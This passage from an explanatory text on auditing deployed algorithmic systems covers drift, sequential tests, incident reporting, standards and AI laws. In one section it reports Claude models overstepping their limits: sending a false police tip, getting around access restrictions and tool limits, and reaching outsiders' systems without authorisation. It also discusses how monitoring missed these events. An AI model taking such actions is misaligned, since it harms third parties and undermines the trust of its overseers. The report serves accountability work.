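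Carrying over old designations also doesn't help tracts that qualified only in a draft. CalMatters (2026) reports that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top quarter in the draft of version 5.0 but not in the final version. The campaign group Brightline Defense (2026) counts 17 such tracts in the Bay Area. OEHHA had corrected some data between the two versions and told CalMatters that the corrections made only "very minor changes" to indicator scores there. Since the ranking is relative, a tract can lose its place when scores change elsewhere, even if its own air is no cleaner. Public scrutiny led to some of the corrections. After residents of Hunters Point in San Francisco questioned their low diesel score, OEHHA found that it had left out part of the state's diesel emissions.

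Huynh told CalMatters that composite scores are for exploring data and that nobody should base decisions on them. That goes too far, because the state has to divide the money somehow, and officials deciding case by case would make the same value judgements less visibly. But the criticism is a good reason to publish a sensitivity analysis with every version, so that communities near the cutoff can see how much their status depends on the formula.

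### Feedback loops

CalEnviroScreen's scores come mostly from data that others collect. A system that learns from its deployer's inspections can create a feedback loop in which its outputs determine what data it gets next.

Suppose an agency oversees two equally large districts, and 10 percent of sites in each break the rules. By chance, past records show six violations in the first district and four in the second. The agency's software sends all 100 of this year's inspections to the district with more recorded violations. Inspectors find 10 there, so the records become 16 and 4. A year later they are 26 and 4, and inspectors have not checked the second district in either year.

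The software seems to be right, because it predicted violations in the first district and inspectors found them. Calculating violations per inspection wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the second district has had no recent inspections. A milder rule that divided inspections in proportion to the records would send 60 to the first district and 40 to the second. Inspectors would find about six violations in the first and four in the second. The records would then be 12 and 8, the same ratio as before, so the original chance imbalance would persist indefinitely.

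Uneven reporting can also start such a loop. Jurkevicius and Hsu cite a simulation of predictive policing in which differences in how readily people reported crime shifted the predicted hotspots towards areas where people reported more. They also cite Chinese data in which the number of environmental complaints varied with income and internet access. In their prototype for the two coke plants, they treated complaints as context and not as proof of a violation.

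### Reserving inspections for random selection

The agency can break the loop by choosing some inspection sites at random. If it reserves 20 of the 100 inspections for this, about 10 will fall in each district and will find about one violation there. One year isn't enough, since 10 inspections in the second district have a 35 percent chance of finding nothing. After five years, about 50 random inspections in each district will have found about five violations, making it hard to argue that the second district has far fewer.

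The agency has to compare the results of the random inspections, not the total records. After five years the totals would be about 51 and 9, because the first district would still have received 90 inspections a year.

In this example, random inspections find as many violations as targeted ones, since an inspector finds a violation one time in ten anywhere. When targeting works, random inspections find fewer. Suppose targeted inspections find violations 30 percent of the time and random ones 10 percent. The 20 inspections reserved for random checks then find two violations instead of six, which lowers the total from the 30 that full targeting would find to 26. Inspectors also visit four more law-abiding sites.

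Whether the random inspections are worthwhile depends on what the agency might be missing. If the neglected places had a violation rate of 40 percent, moving the other 80 inspections there would find eight more violations a year. The agency can't know that rate in advance, so the random inspections are a kind of insurance. The forest-alert auditor could also use random inspections to estimate missed clearings.

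### When officials make the final decision

Deployers may object that nobody can attribute effects to an algorithm when a person makes the final decision. The forest-alert agency's officer chooses where to send inspectors and might have chosen the same farms without the software.

An auditor can test this. Suppose the software rates 400 parcels as high risk but hides the rating from the officer for a random half of them. For those, the officer decides from the images and the permit register alone. If the officer sends inspectors to 120 of the 200 parcels with a visible rating and 70 of the 200 without one, the ratings caused about 50 extra visits. If the two numbers were about the same, the auditor would have evidence that the objection is correct. Asking the officer is less reliable, because people don't always know what influenced them.

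The objection is stronger for individual cases. About 70 of the 120 visits would probably have happened anyway, and the auditor can't tell which ones. A farmer who lost two weeks of replanting therefore can't use this test to prove that the software caused the visit, even though the agency can't deny that the software caused dozens of them.

In California, the chain of human decisions is longer. OEHHA calculates the scores, CalEPA designates the communities in a separate process, the legislature has fixed the share of money those communities get, and other agencies choose the projects. OEHHA says it cannot track every use of its tool. Yet funding roughly doubles at the cut-off, even though tracts just above and below it are nearly identical, so officials' judgement of local needs can't explain the jump.

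The comparison measures the effect of a designation under that law, not of the formula alone. If the legislature replaced the cut-off with payments that rose gradually with the score, the same formula would produce no such jump. The estimate also doesn't show who is to blame, since OEHHA, CalEPA and the legislature each made a choice that contributed to the result.

Auditors should therefore look for the decision that would have to change to prevent the harm. Suppose the forest-alert officer sends inspectors to small farms but only telephones the owners of large ranches with the same risk score. Retraining the classifier would leave that difference in place, so the agency would have to change the officer's instructions.

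## Auditing a system that changes after launch

An audit estimates the effects of a system as it ran at the time. A year later, the forest-alert agency may have a new version of the classifier, images from another satellite and an officer who uses the list differently. Some of these changes show up in the agency's data the same week, but others can be detected only after inspectors have visited enough parcels.

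### Four kinds of change

Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes a system behave differently than it did in testing. One form is a change in the inputs. Suppose the agency's images start coming from a new satellite whose sensor records infrared light a little more strongly. The forest is the same, but the classifier now receives images unlike those it learned from. An auditor can detect this without field visits by comparing the new images with last year's. If the two satellites overlap for a few weeks, the auditor can also run the classifier on both satellites' images of the same parcels. If it flags 12 of 1,000 parcels from the old satellite's images and 31 from the new satellite's images taken the same day, the sensor is almost certainly responsible. Inspectors would still have to find out which set of flags is more accurate.

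The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change. In a normal year, a bare canopy nearly always means somebody has felled the trees, but in a severe drought it may mean living trees have dropped their leaves. The auditor would notice more brown images, but only site visits would show how many of the extra flags were false. Other changes leave no trace in the images. If the government legalised clearing for firebreaks, the number of flags might stay the same while more of them became false. The auditor could not detect this from the images, but could predict it by reading the new law.

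A software update is easy to detect if the vendor announces it or the agency logs the model version. The auditor can run last year's images through both versions and list the parcels where the results differ. Inspectors have already visited some of those parcels, so the auditor can check whether the new results are better there, though only for the forest as it was last year.

In a change of use, the model and the images stay the same but people use the output differently. For example, the agency might start sending every flagged farmer an automatic order to stop work instead of sending an inspector first. The share of false flags wouldn't change, but each one would do more harm. The auditor can learn about this from staff and from the record of orders long before any ground truth arrives.

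### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveys what makes AI systems hard to monitor after launch. The researchers drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

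The result is six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies them to the forest-alert agency:

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of flags that prove false |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Weeks in which the satellite feed failed |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How often the officer overrides a flag |
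| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Signs that somebody is removing farms from the list |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Whether farmers receive the notices the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wide effects on people? | Whether clearing has moved to the next region |

Rao and colleagues divide the problems into gaps, which are areas given too little attention, and barriers, which are known obstacles. The gaps that affect every category are a lack of trusted guidelines, poor visibility into models and their data, and weak arrangements for sharing information. The barriers include cost, a shortage of qualified staff, competitive pressure, privacy, and the speed at which vendors release new features. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a field study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

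Other problems belong to one category. Those in functionality include detecting drift, setting a baseline to measure it against, and obtaining ground truth. Dolin and colleagues, whom the survey cites, describe ground truth as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". In human factors, nobody knows enough about how users change their behaviour in response to a system. Pop-up surveys are a poor way to find out because the people who answer tend to be unhappy. Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the literature, which may mean that researchers are neglecting a problem practitioners face every day.

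The survey is good evidence of what worries experts, but it can't show how common each problem is. It mainly concerns generative AI, which may answer the same question differently each time. A forest classifier is easier to audit in that respect because it normally gives the same answer to the same image. The survey also leaves some basic questions open. NIST's *New Report*, a summary for the public, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the unsettled questions.

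### Auditing as continuous monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as monitoring for "constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a measurable criterion, such as the rule that no more than a third of flags on small farms may be false. Nobody can directly observe whether the system satisfies it, because ground truth is late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. The auditor therefore estimates the risk that the system is breaking the constraint, updates the estimate as results come in, and calls for action when the risk passes a limit.

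The deployer then corrects the system, usually without time to retrain the whole model, and the auditor keeps watching. Vadlamani and colleagues would count the audit as a success if the corrected model satisfies the constraint. This approach suits a changing system better than a single verdict does, but it gives the vendor a reason to improve only what the auditor measures. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the same worry as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, the forest-alert vendor could meet the limit on small farms by flagging fewer of them, but the system could then miss more clearing there.

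One recommended method uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set contains the true answer at a stated rate, such as 90 percent of the time, and an auditor can check whether the sets are equally reliable for different groups. The guarantee requires the audit data to be exchangeable with the data used to set up the method, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. This condition is weaker than the usual assumption of independent cases, but a drought would still break it, because the cases after the drought would differ from those before.

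The proposal is a position paper, not a test of a running system. Safety constraints still lack agreed definitions, so Vadlamani and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields such as environmental law that already have specific, measurable rules.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Testing one system repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, just as testing many groups at once does. An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent only if the auditor runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An auditor who tests each month's new results separately has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Pooling each month's results with all the earlier ones helps because the samples then overlap, but ten evenly spaced tests on growing data still give a false alarm about 19 percent of the time. An auditor who never stops testing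 will eventually get a false alarm.

Simple rules without any test have the same weakness. An earlier section suggested that the agency might return to its old patrols in any month when more than half of all flags prove false. Suppose inspectors check eight flags a month and the true share of false flags stays at 30 percent. By chance alone, more than half of the eight will be false in about 6 percent of months, so the agency has roughly an even chance of switching off its alerts within a year even though nothing has changed.

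The Bonferroni correction is little help here because the auditor must know in advance how many tests there will be, and a system may run for one year or ten.

### A sequential test

A sequential test allows the auditor to check the evidence after every result and stop at any time. Vadlamani and colleagues point to research on these tests by Ramdas and others. A simple version needs only multiplication. Suppose the vendor has retrained the classifier and claims that at most 10 percent of alerts are now false. The auditor starts a score at 1. Whenever an inspector checks an alert, the auditor multiplies the score by 2 if the alert was false and by 8/9 if it was correct. If the score reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim.

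The multipliers come from comparing a false-alert rate of 20 percent with one of 10 percent. A false alert is twice as likely under the higher rate, and a correct alert is 80/90, or 8/9, as likely. A score of 6 therefore means that the results so far are six times as likely if the rate is 20 percent as if it is 10. This is how the score would develop if the results matched each rate exactly:

| Alerts checked | Score if 10% are false | Score if 20% are false |
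|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 14.4 |
| 70 | 0.08 | 22.4 |

The average length of the test follows from logarithms. Each false alert adds 0.6931 to the natural logarithm of the score, and each correct one subtracts 0.1178. At a true rate of 20 percent, the average gain per alert is

0.2 × 0.6931 − 0.8 × 0.1178 = 0.0444

The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, and dividing this by 0.0444 gives an average of about 67 checked alerts. The real average is a few higher, because the last doubling usually carries the score past 20. An ordinary fixed-sample test would need about 70 alerts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the same rate, so being able to look at the results at any time adds few if any alerts on average, though an unlucky run can take much longer.

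If the vendor's claim is true, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks. If exactly 10 percent of alerts are false, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1. Suppose the auditor always stops when the score reaches 20. If that happened more than one time in 20, those cases alone would bring the average above 1, because no other score can be negative to offset them. This bound is called Ville's inequality.

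The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the true rate is 15 percent, the vendor's claim is false, but this test would need roughly 800 alerts to show it. Below about 14.5 percent, the score tends to fall and the test will probably never reject the claim, so a low score never proves the claim true. An auditor who wants to detect a rate of 15 percent should use multipliers of 1.5 and 17/18, and would then need about 250 alerts.

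Several ordinary mistakes break the guarantee:

- Inspectors choose which alerts to check. If they go first to the ones that look doubtful, the score can reach 20 even though the claim is true. The auditor has to check every alert or pick them at random.
- Errors come in clusters. Five false alerts from one orchard multiply the score by 32, which is enough to reject the claim by itself. The auditor should count them as one case.
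- Results arrive in a biased order. Farmers may telephone about a false alert the same day, while confirming illegal clearing takes weeks. The auditor should enter results in the order of the alerts.
- Inspectors make mistakes. If they record 5 percent of correct alerts as false, a true rate of 10 percent looks like 14.5 percent, and the average multiplier rises to 1.05.
- The auditor changes the rules along the way, for instance by restarting the score at 1 whenever it gets low. Each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

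The vendor also has to mean that the chance of a false alert is at most 10 percent at any time of year. A system with 5 percent false alerts in the wet season and 25 percent in the dry season might average less than 10 percent and still fail the test, as the farmers would perhaps want.

The test reacts slowly after a long good record. After 200 alerts with 20 false, the score is about 0.0007. If a drought then raised the rate of false alerts to 20 percent, the score would take about 230 more alerts to reach 20. One remedy is to start a new score each quarter and require it to reach 80 instead of 20. The chance of a false alarm over the four quarters is still at most 5 percent, and the test needs about 100 alerts to detect a rate of 20 percent.

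### Incident reports

A statistical test can only find the kind of failure it counts. To find other failures, a deployer relies partly on incident reports, which are accounts of single events where a system caused harm or nearly did. A useful report gives the date, the model version, what happened, who was affected and how somebody noticed. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

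Most AI incidents probably never reach an incident database. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies have little incentive to report and that what people hear about depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that there is no central body to report to, that each database has its own criteria, and that "AI incident" has no settled meaning. People who are harmed may not know that they can report it, or may find the form too much trouble. Nobody will report a harm that is spread too thinly for any one person to see, such as late flags that leave each of 5,000 villagers with a little less firewood.

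Under-reporting makes trends in harm hard to judge. Suppose the forest-alert agency receives 40 reports one year, and 60 the next, from farmers who lost replanting time. If 10 percent of affected farmers filed a report in the first year and 20 percent did in the second, after the agency put a telephone number on its notices, the number of affected farmers fell from 400 to 300. A manager who looked only at the raw count would conclude that the system had become worse, and might remove the telephone number. The auditor can estimate the reporting rate by asking a random sample of visited farmers whether they lost time and whether they reported it.

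### Late detection at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The actions occurred during tests and internal use, but the websites belonged to outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

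The best-known case is a false police tip. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and wrote that it might have information about one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions had listed the harms they could think of, which did not include sending a false tip through a form.

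Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The spam label prevented any damage to the case, but it also meant the police had no reason to complain. Only Anthropic had records that could show where the tip came from.

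The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though 81 days actually passed between the tip and the notice. Those two dates don't show how much of the delay came from finding the tip and how much from reporting it. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting calls for a deadline, so an incident log should record separately when an event happened, when somebody discovered it and when the people affected heard about it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

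Anthropic had already missed a more serious event. During cybersecurity tests, its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems because a faulty set-up connected them to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. The automated search that chose those transcripts had overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

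The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The larger search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it relies on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models. Vadlamani and colleagues ask of such arrangements, "who audits the auditor?" People could read a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan did not pick out. But if they read 3,000 and found nothing, they could conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident, so as many as 470,000 or so still could. For events this rare, it's more useful to check that the search covers every place where they could occur.

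### When an audit should lapse

An audit finding lapses when it no longer supports a claim about the system in use. Different findings from one audit can lapse at different times, because they rest on different parts of the system. For the forest-alert agency, the rules might be:

- The false-flag rate on small farms lapses when the vendor updates the classifier, the images come from a new satellite, or the agency changes the threshold for a flag.
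- The finding that permit entries are late survives all of these, but lapses when the permit office changes how it works.
- The estimate of lost replanting days lapses when the agency changes what happens after a flag.
- If the director adopts a new criterion, the measured rates still stand, but the verdict of pass or fail does not.

If a drift alarm, a serious incident or a sequential score of 20 casts doubt on a favourable finding, that finding should also be suspended until the auditor has investigated.

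Vendors release many small updates, and a full audit after each would be too expensive. Instead, the auditor can run 3,000 randomly chosen stored images through the old and new versions. If the two versions give the same answer for every image, they probably differ on fewer than one in 1,000 images of that kind, and the auditor can keep the earlier finding. If some answers differ, inspectors can start with the parcels in those images.

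Unfavourable findings, unlike favourable ones, should remain in force after an update. If they lapsed with every update, a vendor could get rid of a bad result by changing a line of code. The finding that the classifier mistakes orchards for forest should stand until somebody tests it on new orchards and shows that it no longer does.

Every favourable finding should also have an expiry date, since some changes don't trigger an alarm. A year is a sensible limit for a system used in a forest, since by then it has operated in every season. An audit that covered only January to June should expire sooner if the dry season begins in July, because the auditor has no evidence of how the classifier handles leafless trees.

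## Standards and legal duties

The forest-alert agency has to commission an audit, or put expiry dates on the findings, only if a law, a contract or a standard it has promised to follow requires it. A standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations, usually written by a committee of experts. It can specify how an organisation manages its AI, how well a system must perform, or who may audit it. Most general AI standards concern management and few limit errors, so an agency could hold a management certificate even if it sent inspectors to the wrong farms half the time.

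### How an organisation manages AI

The main management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it has to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself at planned intervals and correct what it finds. It must also compare its safeguards with the standard's list of 38 and explain any it leaves out. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, whose auditors check that it meets these requirements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

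The certificate shows that the organisation has a working routine for finding and handling problems. It does not show that any system is accurate or fair, because the organisation sets its own targets. If the agency had set a target of at most 60 percent false flags on small farms, its actual rate of 55 percent would have met it. The organisation also chooses what the certificate covers, so a reader should check the scope statement. For example, an agency could include its press office chatbot and leave out its forest alerts.

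ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to assess a single AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It would help the agency consider the effects on farmers and villagers before it buys a classifier. But it contains recommendations rather than requirements, so organizations can't be certified against it, and a claim to have followed it shows only that somebody made an assessment.

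NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It groups the work under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (understand the setting), measure (test) and manage (act on the results). One item recommends assessing the environmental impact of training and running a model, but it sets no limit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the US campaign group Transparency Coalition, calls the framework the only generally recognised one for AI risk, which overlooks ISO's standard. It adds that NIST is updating the framework and that state lawmakers use it as a baseline. NIST issues no certificates, so a vendor's claim to be "aligned with NIST" is the vendor's own opinion.

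### How well a system must perform

Older fields have numerical standards. The EU's 2008 air quality directive, which a newer one is replacing, limits the measurement uncertainty of fixed nitrogen dioxide monitors to 15 percent. An auditor can test a monitor against that figure whether or not the monitor contains AI. No comparable rule limits how much clearing a forest-alert system may miss. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify a number. New York City's hiring law specifies what to measure but doesn't set a passing score.

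Public audit offices have written guides that cover both management and performance. GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework gives auditors questions and procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning, which covers model testing in more detail. Under both guides, auditors must ask for results, but the audited agency or the law it works under still has to set the threshold those results must meet.

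Public audit offices produce findings instead of certificates. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. One that failed was a police system for predicting where crimes would happen, which the police had not checked for bias. A favourable finding from such an office is better evidence than a management certificate because the office chose the system and the questions, but the finding covers only the period and issues it examined.

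### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their audit teams must know about AI. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against these requirements. Accreditation shows that the certifier is competent to judge a management system. The accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the agency's routines, and the agency examines its own flags, but none of them is required to visit a forest.

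Public auditors don't need accreditation, because a statute gives them their powers. The guides from GAO and the European audit offices help them use those powers.

### When the EU AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act is the broadest law in this area. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the act, came into force and postponed them:

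- On 2 December 2027 the duties begin for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, policing and infrastructure.
- On 2 August 2028 they begin for AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.
- By 2 August 2030 providers and deployers must bring older high-risk systems into line if the systems are meant for public authorities.

Any other system already in use when the duties begin is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. A private water company could therefore run an unchanged system indefinitely without complying, while a public water authority using the same software would have to comply by August 2030.

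The postponement covers the rules on classification and the main duties of providers (the act's term for developers and vendors) and deployers. The amendment did not postpone the articles on monitoring after sale and incident reports, which are in another chapter. But those articles also concern high-risk systems, so in practice they will have little effect before December 2027.

### Which environmental uses count as high-risk

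Environmental monitoring is not among the eight areas in Annex III, which William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An environmental system is high-risk only if it falls within one of these or is a safety component of a regulated product. On a plain reading of the text, common uses divide like this:

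| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a forest map or a weather forecast | No | No entry covers it |
| Ranking factories for pollution inspections | Usually not | The law-enforcement entries concern people, not companies |
| Stopping a drinking-water intake when a sensor suggests contamination | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of water |
| Scheduling a waterworks' pumps to save electricity | Usually not | Efficiency alone is not a safety function |
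| Deciding which flood calls get a rescue boat first | Yes | Annex III covers the dispatch of emergency services |
| Sorting wildlife photographs into animals and people | Probably not | The software identifies nobody |
| Recognising individual people in those photographs | Yes | It is remote biometric identification |
| Ranking districts for environmental money | Usually not | The entry on public benefits concerns individuals' eligibility |

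The water entries depend on the term "safety component". The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a passage in the act's preamble, justifies the rule because the failure of such a component may endanger lives on a large scale. The 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The pump software would therefore be high-risk if a fault could let sewage into the drinking water.

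The European Commission has drafted guidance, with examples, on which AI systems count as high-risk. The draft is not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. A system within Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a minor task, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes.

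For the forest-alert agency, the closest area is law enforcement, which includes AI that authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or to profile people during criminal investigations. The agency's classifier classifies land, so it seems to fall outside this area. But if illegal clearing were a crime that the agency itself investigated, and the agency added each landholder's past convictions to the ranking, the system would be assessing people and would probably be high-risk.

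The agency would also legally become the system's provider, because it had changed the system's purpose. Under the 2026 amendment, the vendor would have to give the agency technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The vendor can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and a cautious vendor will presumably do so.

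### What the act requires of a high-risk system

Four of the act's duties produce evidence that an auditor could use.

**Records.** The system must log events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years. Six months can be too short for an audit. In the forest case, the agency's auditor asked for a year of alerts, but a deployer that deleted its logs after six months could supply only one season. The logs also record only what the system did, so a deployer could meet this duty and still be unable to calculate any error rates.

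**Conformity assessment.** A high-risk system must be checked against the act's requirements before it goes on sale or into use, and again after a substantial modification. In most of Annex III, the provider does the check. An outside body may have to assess biometric systems and some regulated products, and the amendment's list of what outside bodies can be authorised to assess includes only those two groups. The provider of the contamination sensor at a waterworks would therefore assess it without an outside body, and the authorities could demand the file supporting that assessment.

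After a sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. The original act required the Commission to set a template for that plan in binding rules. The amendment replaces those rules with guidance, which is due by 2 September 2027.

A provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. Serious environmental harm counts as a serious incident, but the duty applies only to systems that are high-risk for some other reason. The act would therefore not require anyone to report a month-long failure of a forest-alert system that let loggers clear a valley.

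Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems must usually also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The act exempts systems used in critical infrastructure, which include many of the environmental systems it classes as high-risk.

None of these duties amounts to an independent audit in the ordinary sense, though public authorities can carry out something close to one. The amendment lets the EU's AI Office enter business premises, copy records, demand access to a system and appoint outside auditors to help. These powers mainly cover companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise the rest.

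The amendment also eases one obstacle to measuring unequal treatment, the lack of data on ethnicity. Deployers, including those whose systems are not high-risk, may now process this data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that the processing is strictly necessary and that other data would not suffice, restrict who sees the data, and delete it afterwards. The article does not require anyone to look for bias, so it helps only agencies that already want to.

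### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of developers of the most powerful AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

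The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded final passage, applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of companies meet both conditions.

Each of these companies has to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and then follow it. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping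 its developer's or user's control.

An independent auditor examines each year whether the company has substantially complied with the rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The report must describe material departures from the rules, the company's internal controls and the audit's methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

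A clean report will show that a company did what its framework promised, but not that the promises were good, because the company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Management certificates have the same weakness, but the stakes here are much larger. The law improves on a certificate in one respect, because outsiders can compare the framework with a version of the report and criticise both.

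Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute relies on a profession that does not exist. The law requires "generally accepted auditing standards", demonstrated competence and access to people who understand the safety of these models. Financial auditors have the standards and some AI researchers have the knowledge, but few organisations have both, and lawmakers allowed about 18 months to prepare.

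### California's auditor laws

California began by establishing a framework for third-party AI auditors through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, calls them "new audit requirements", but neither bill requires anyone to have an audit.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising them and procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer or deployer to hire such an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

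An earlier version of the law would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer. Under its deleted wording, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. That is the safer rule while nobody knows how reliable the auditors will be, because under the earlier one a careless certificate would have made it harder for victims to win their cases.

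AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law. Under this definition, some uninvited outsiders should not need to register. A conservation group that compares published alerts with its own field notes, for example, isn't examining anyone's internal controls.

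A registered auditor's report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information such as its accreditations, procedures and the standards it applies. Registration does not require an examination, and the state must announce that it is not an endorsement. Recognition under SB 813 should mean more than registration, because officials will have judged the auditor's expertise.

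Illinois starts requiring audits on the day California's criteria for expert auditors are due, a year before California has to open its registry. Companies choosing an auditor for the first round in Illinois may therefore have no official list to consult. Virginia is further behind. The Transparency Coalition reports that the state's legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

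### Whether the forest-alert agency would be audited

Suppose each of these instruments were in force where the agency works:

| Instrument | Must the agency have an audit? | What would the auditor examine? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if it seeks a certificate or a contract demands one | Its routines for managing AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework | No | Nothing, unless the agency asks |
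| Public audit office guides | Only if an office with authority over the agency selects it | Legality, spending, controls and possibly error rates |
| EU AI Act | No, as the system runs now | If it became high-risk, the provider would check it against the act |
| Illinois act | No; the agency is a public body and trains no large model | The developer's handling of catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Whatever another state law required |

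Nothing in the table would require anyone to count the false flags on small farms. The public audit office comes closest, but it may have hundreds of bodies to choose from and might not reach a regional forest agency for years. If the vendor had built its classifier on a very large general-purpose model, the Illinois auditor would ask that model's developer about weapons and cyberattacks, and would have no reason to check how the classifier treats orchards.

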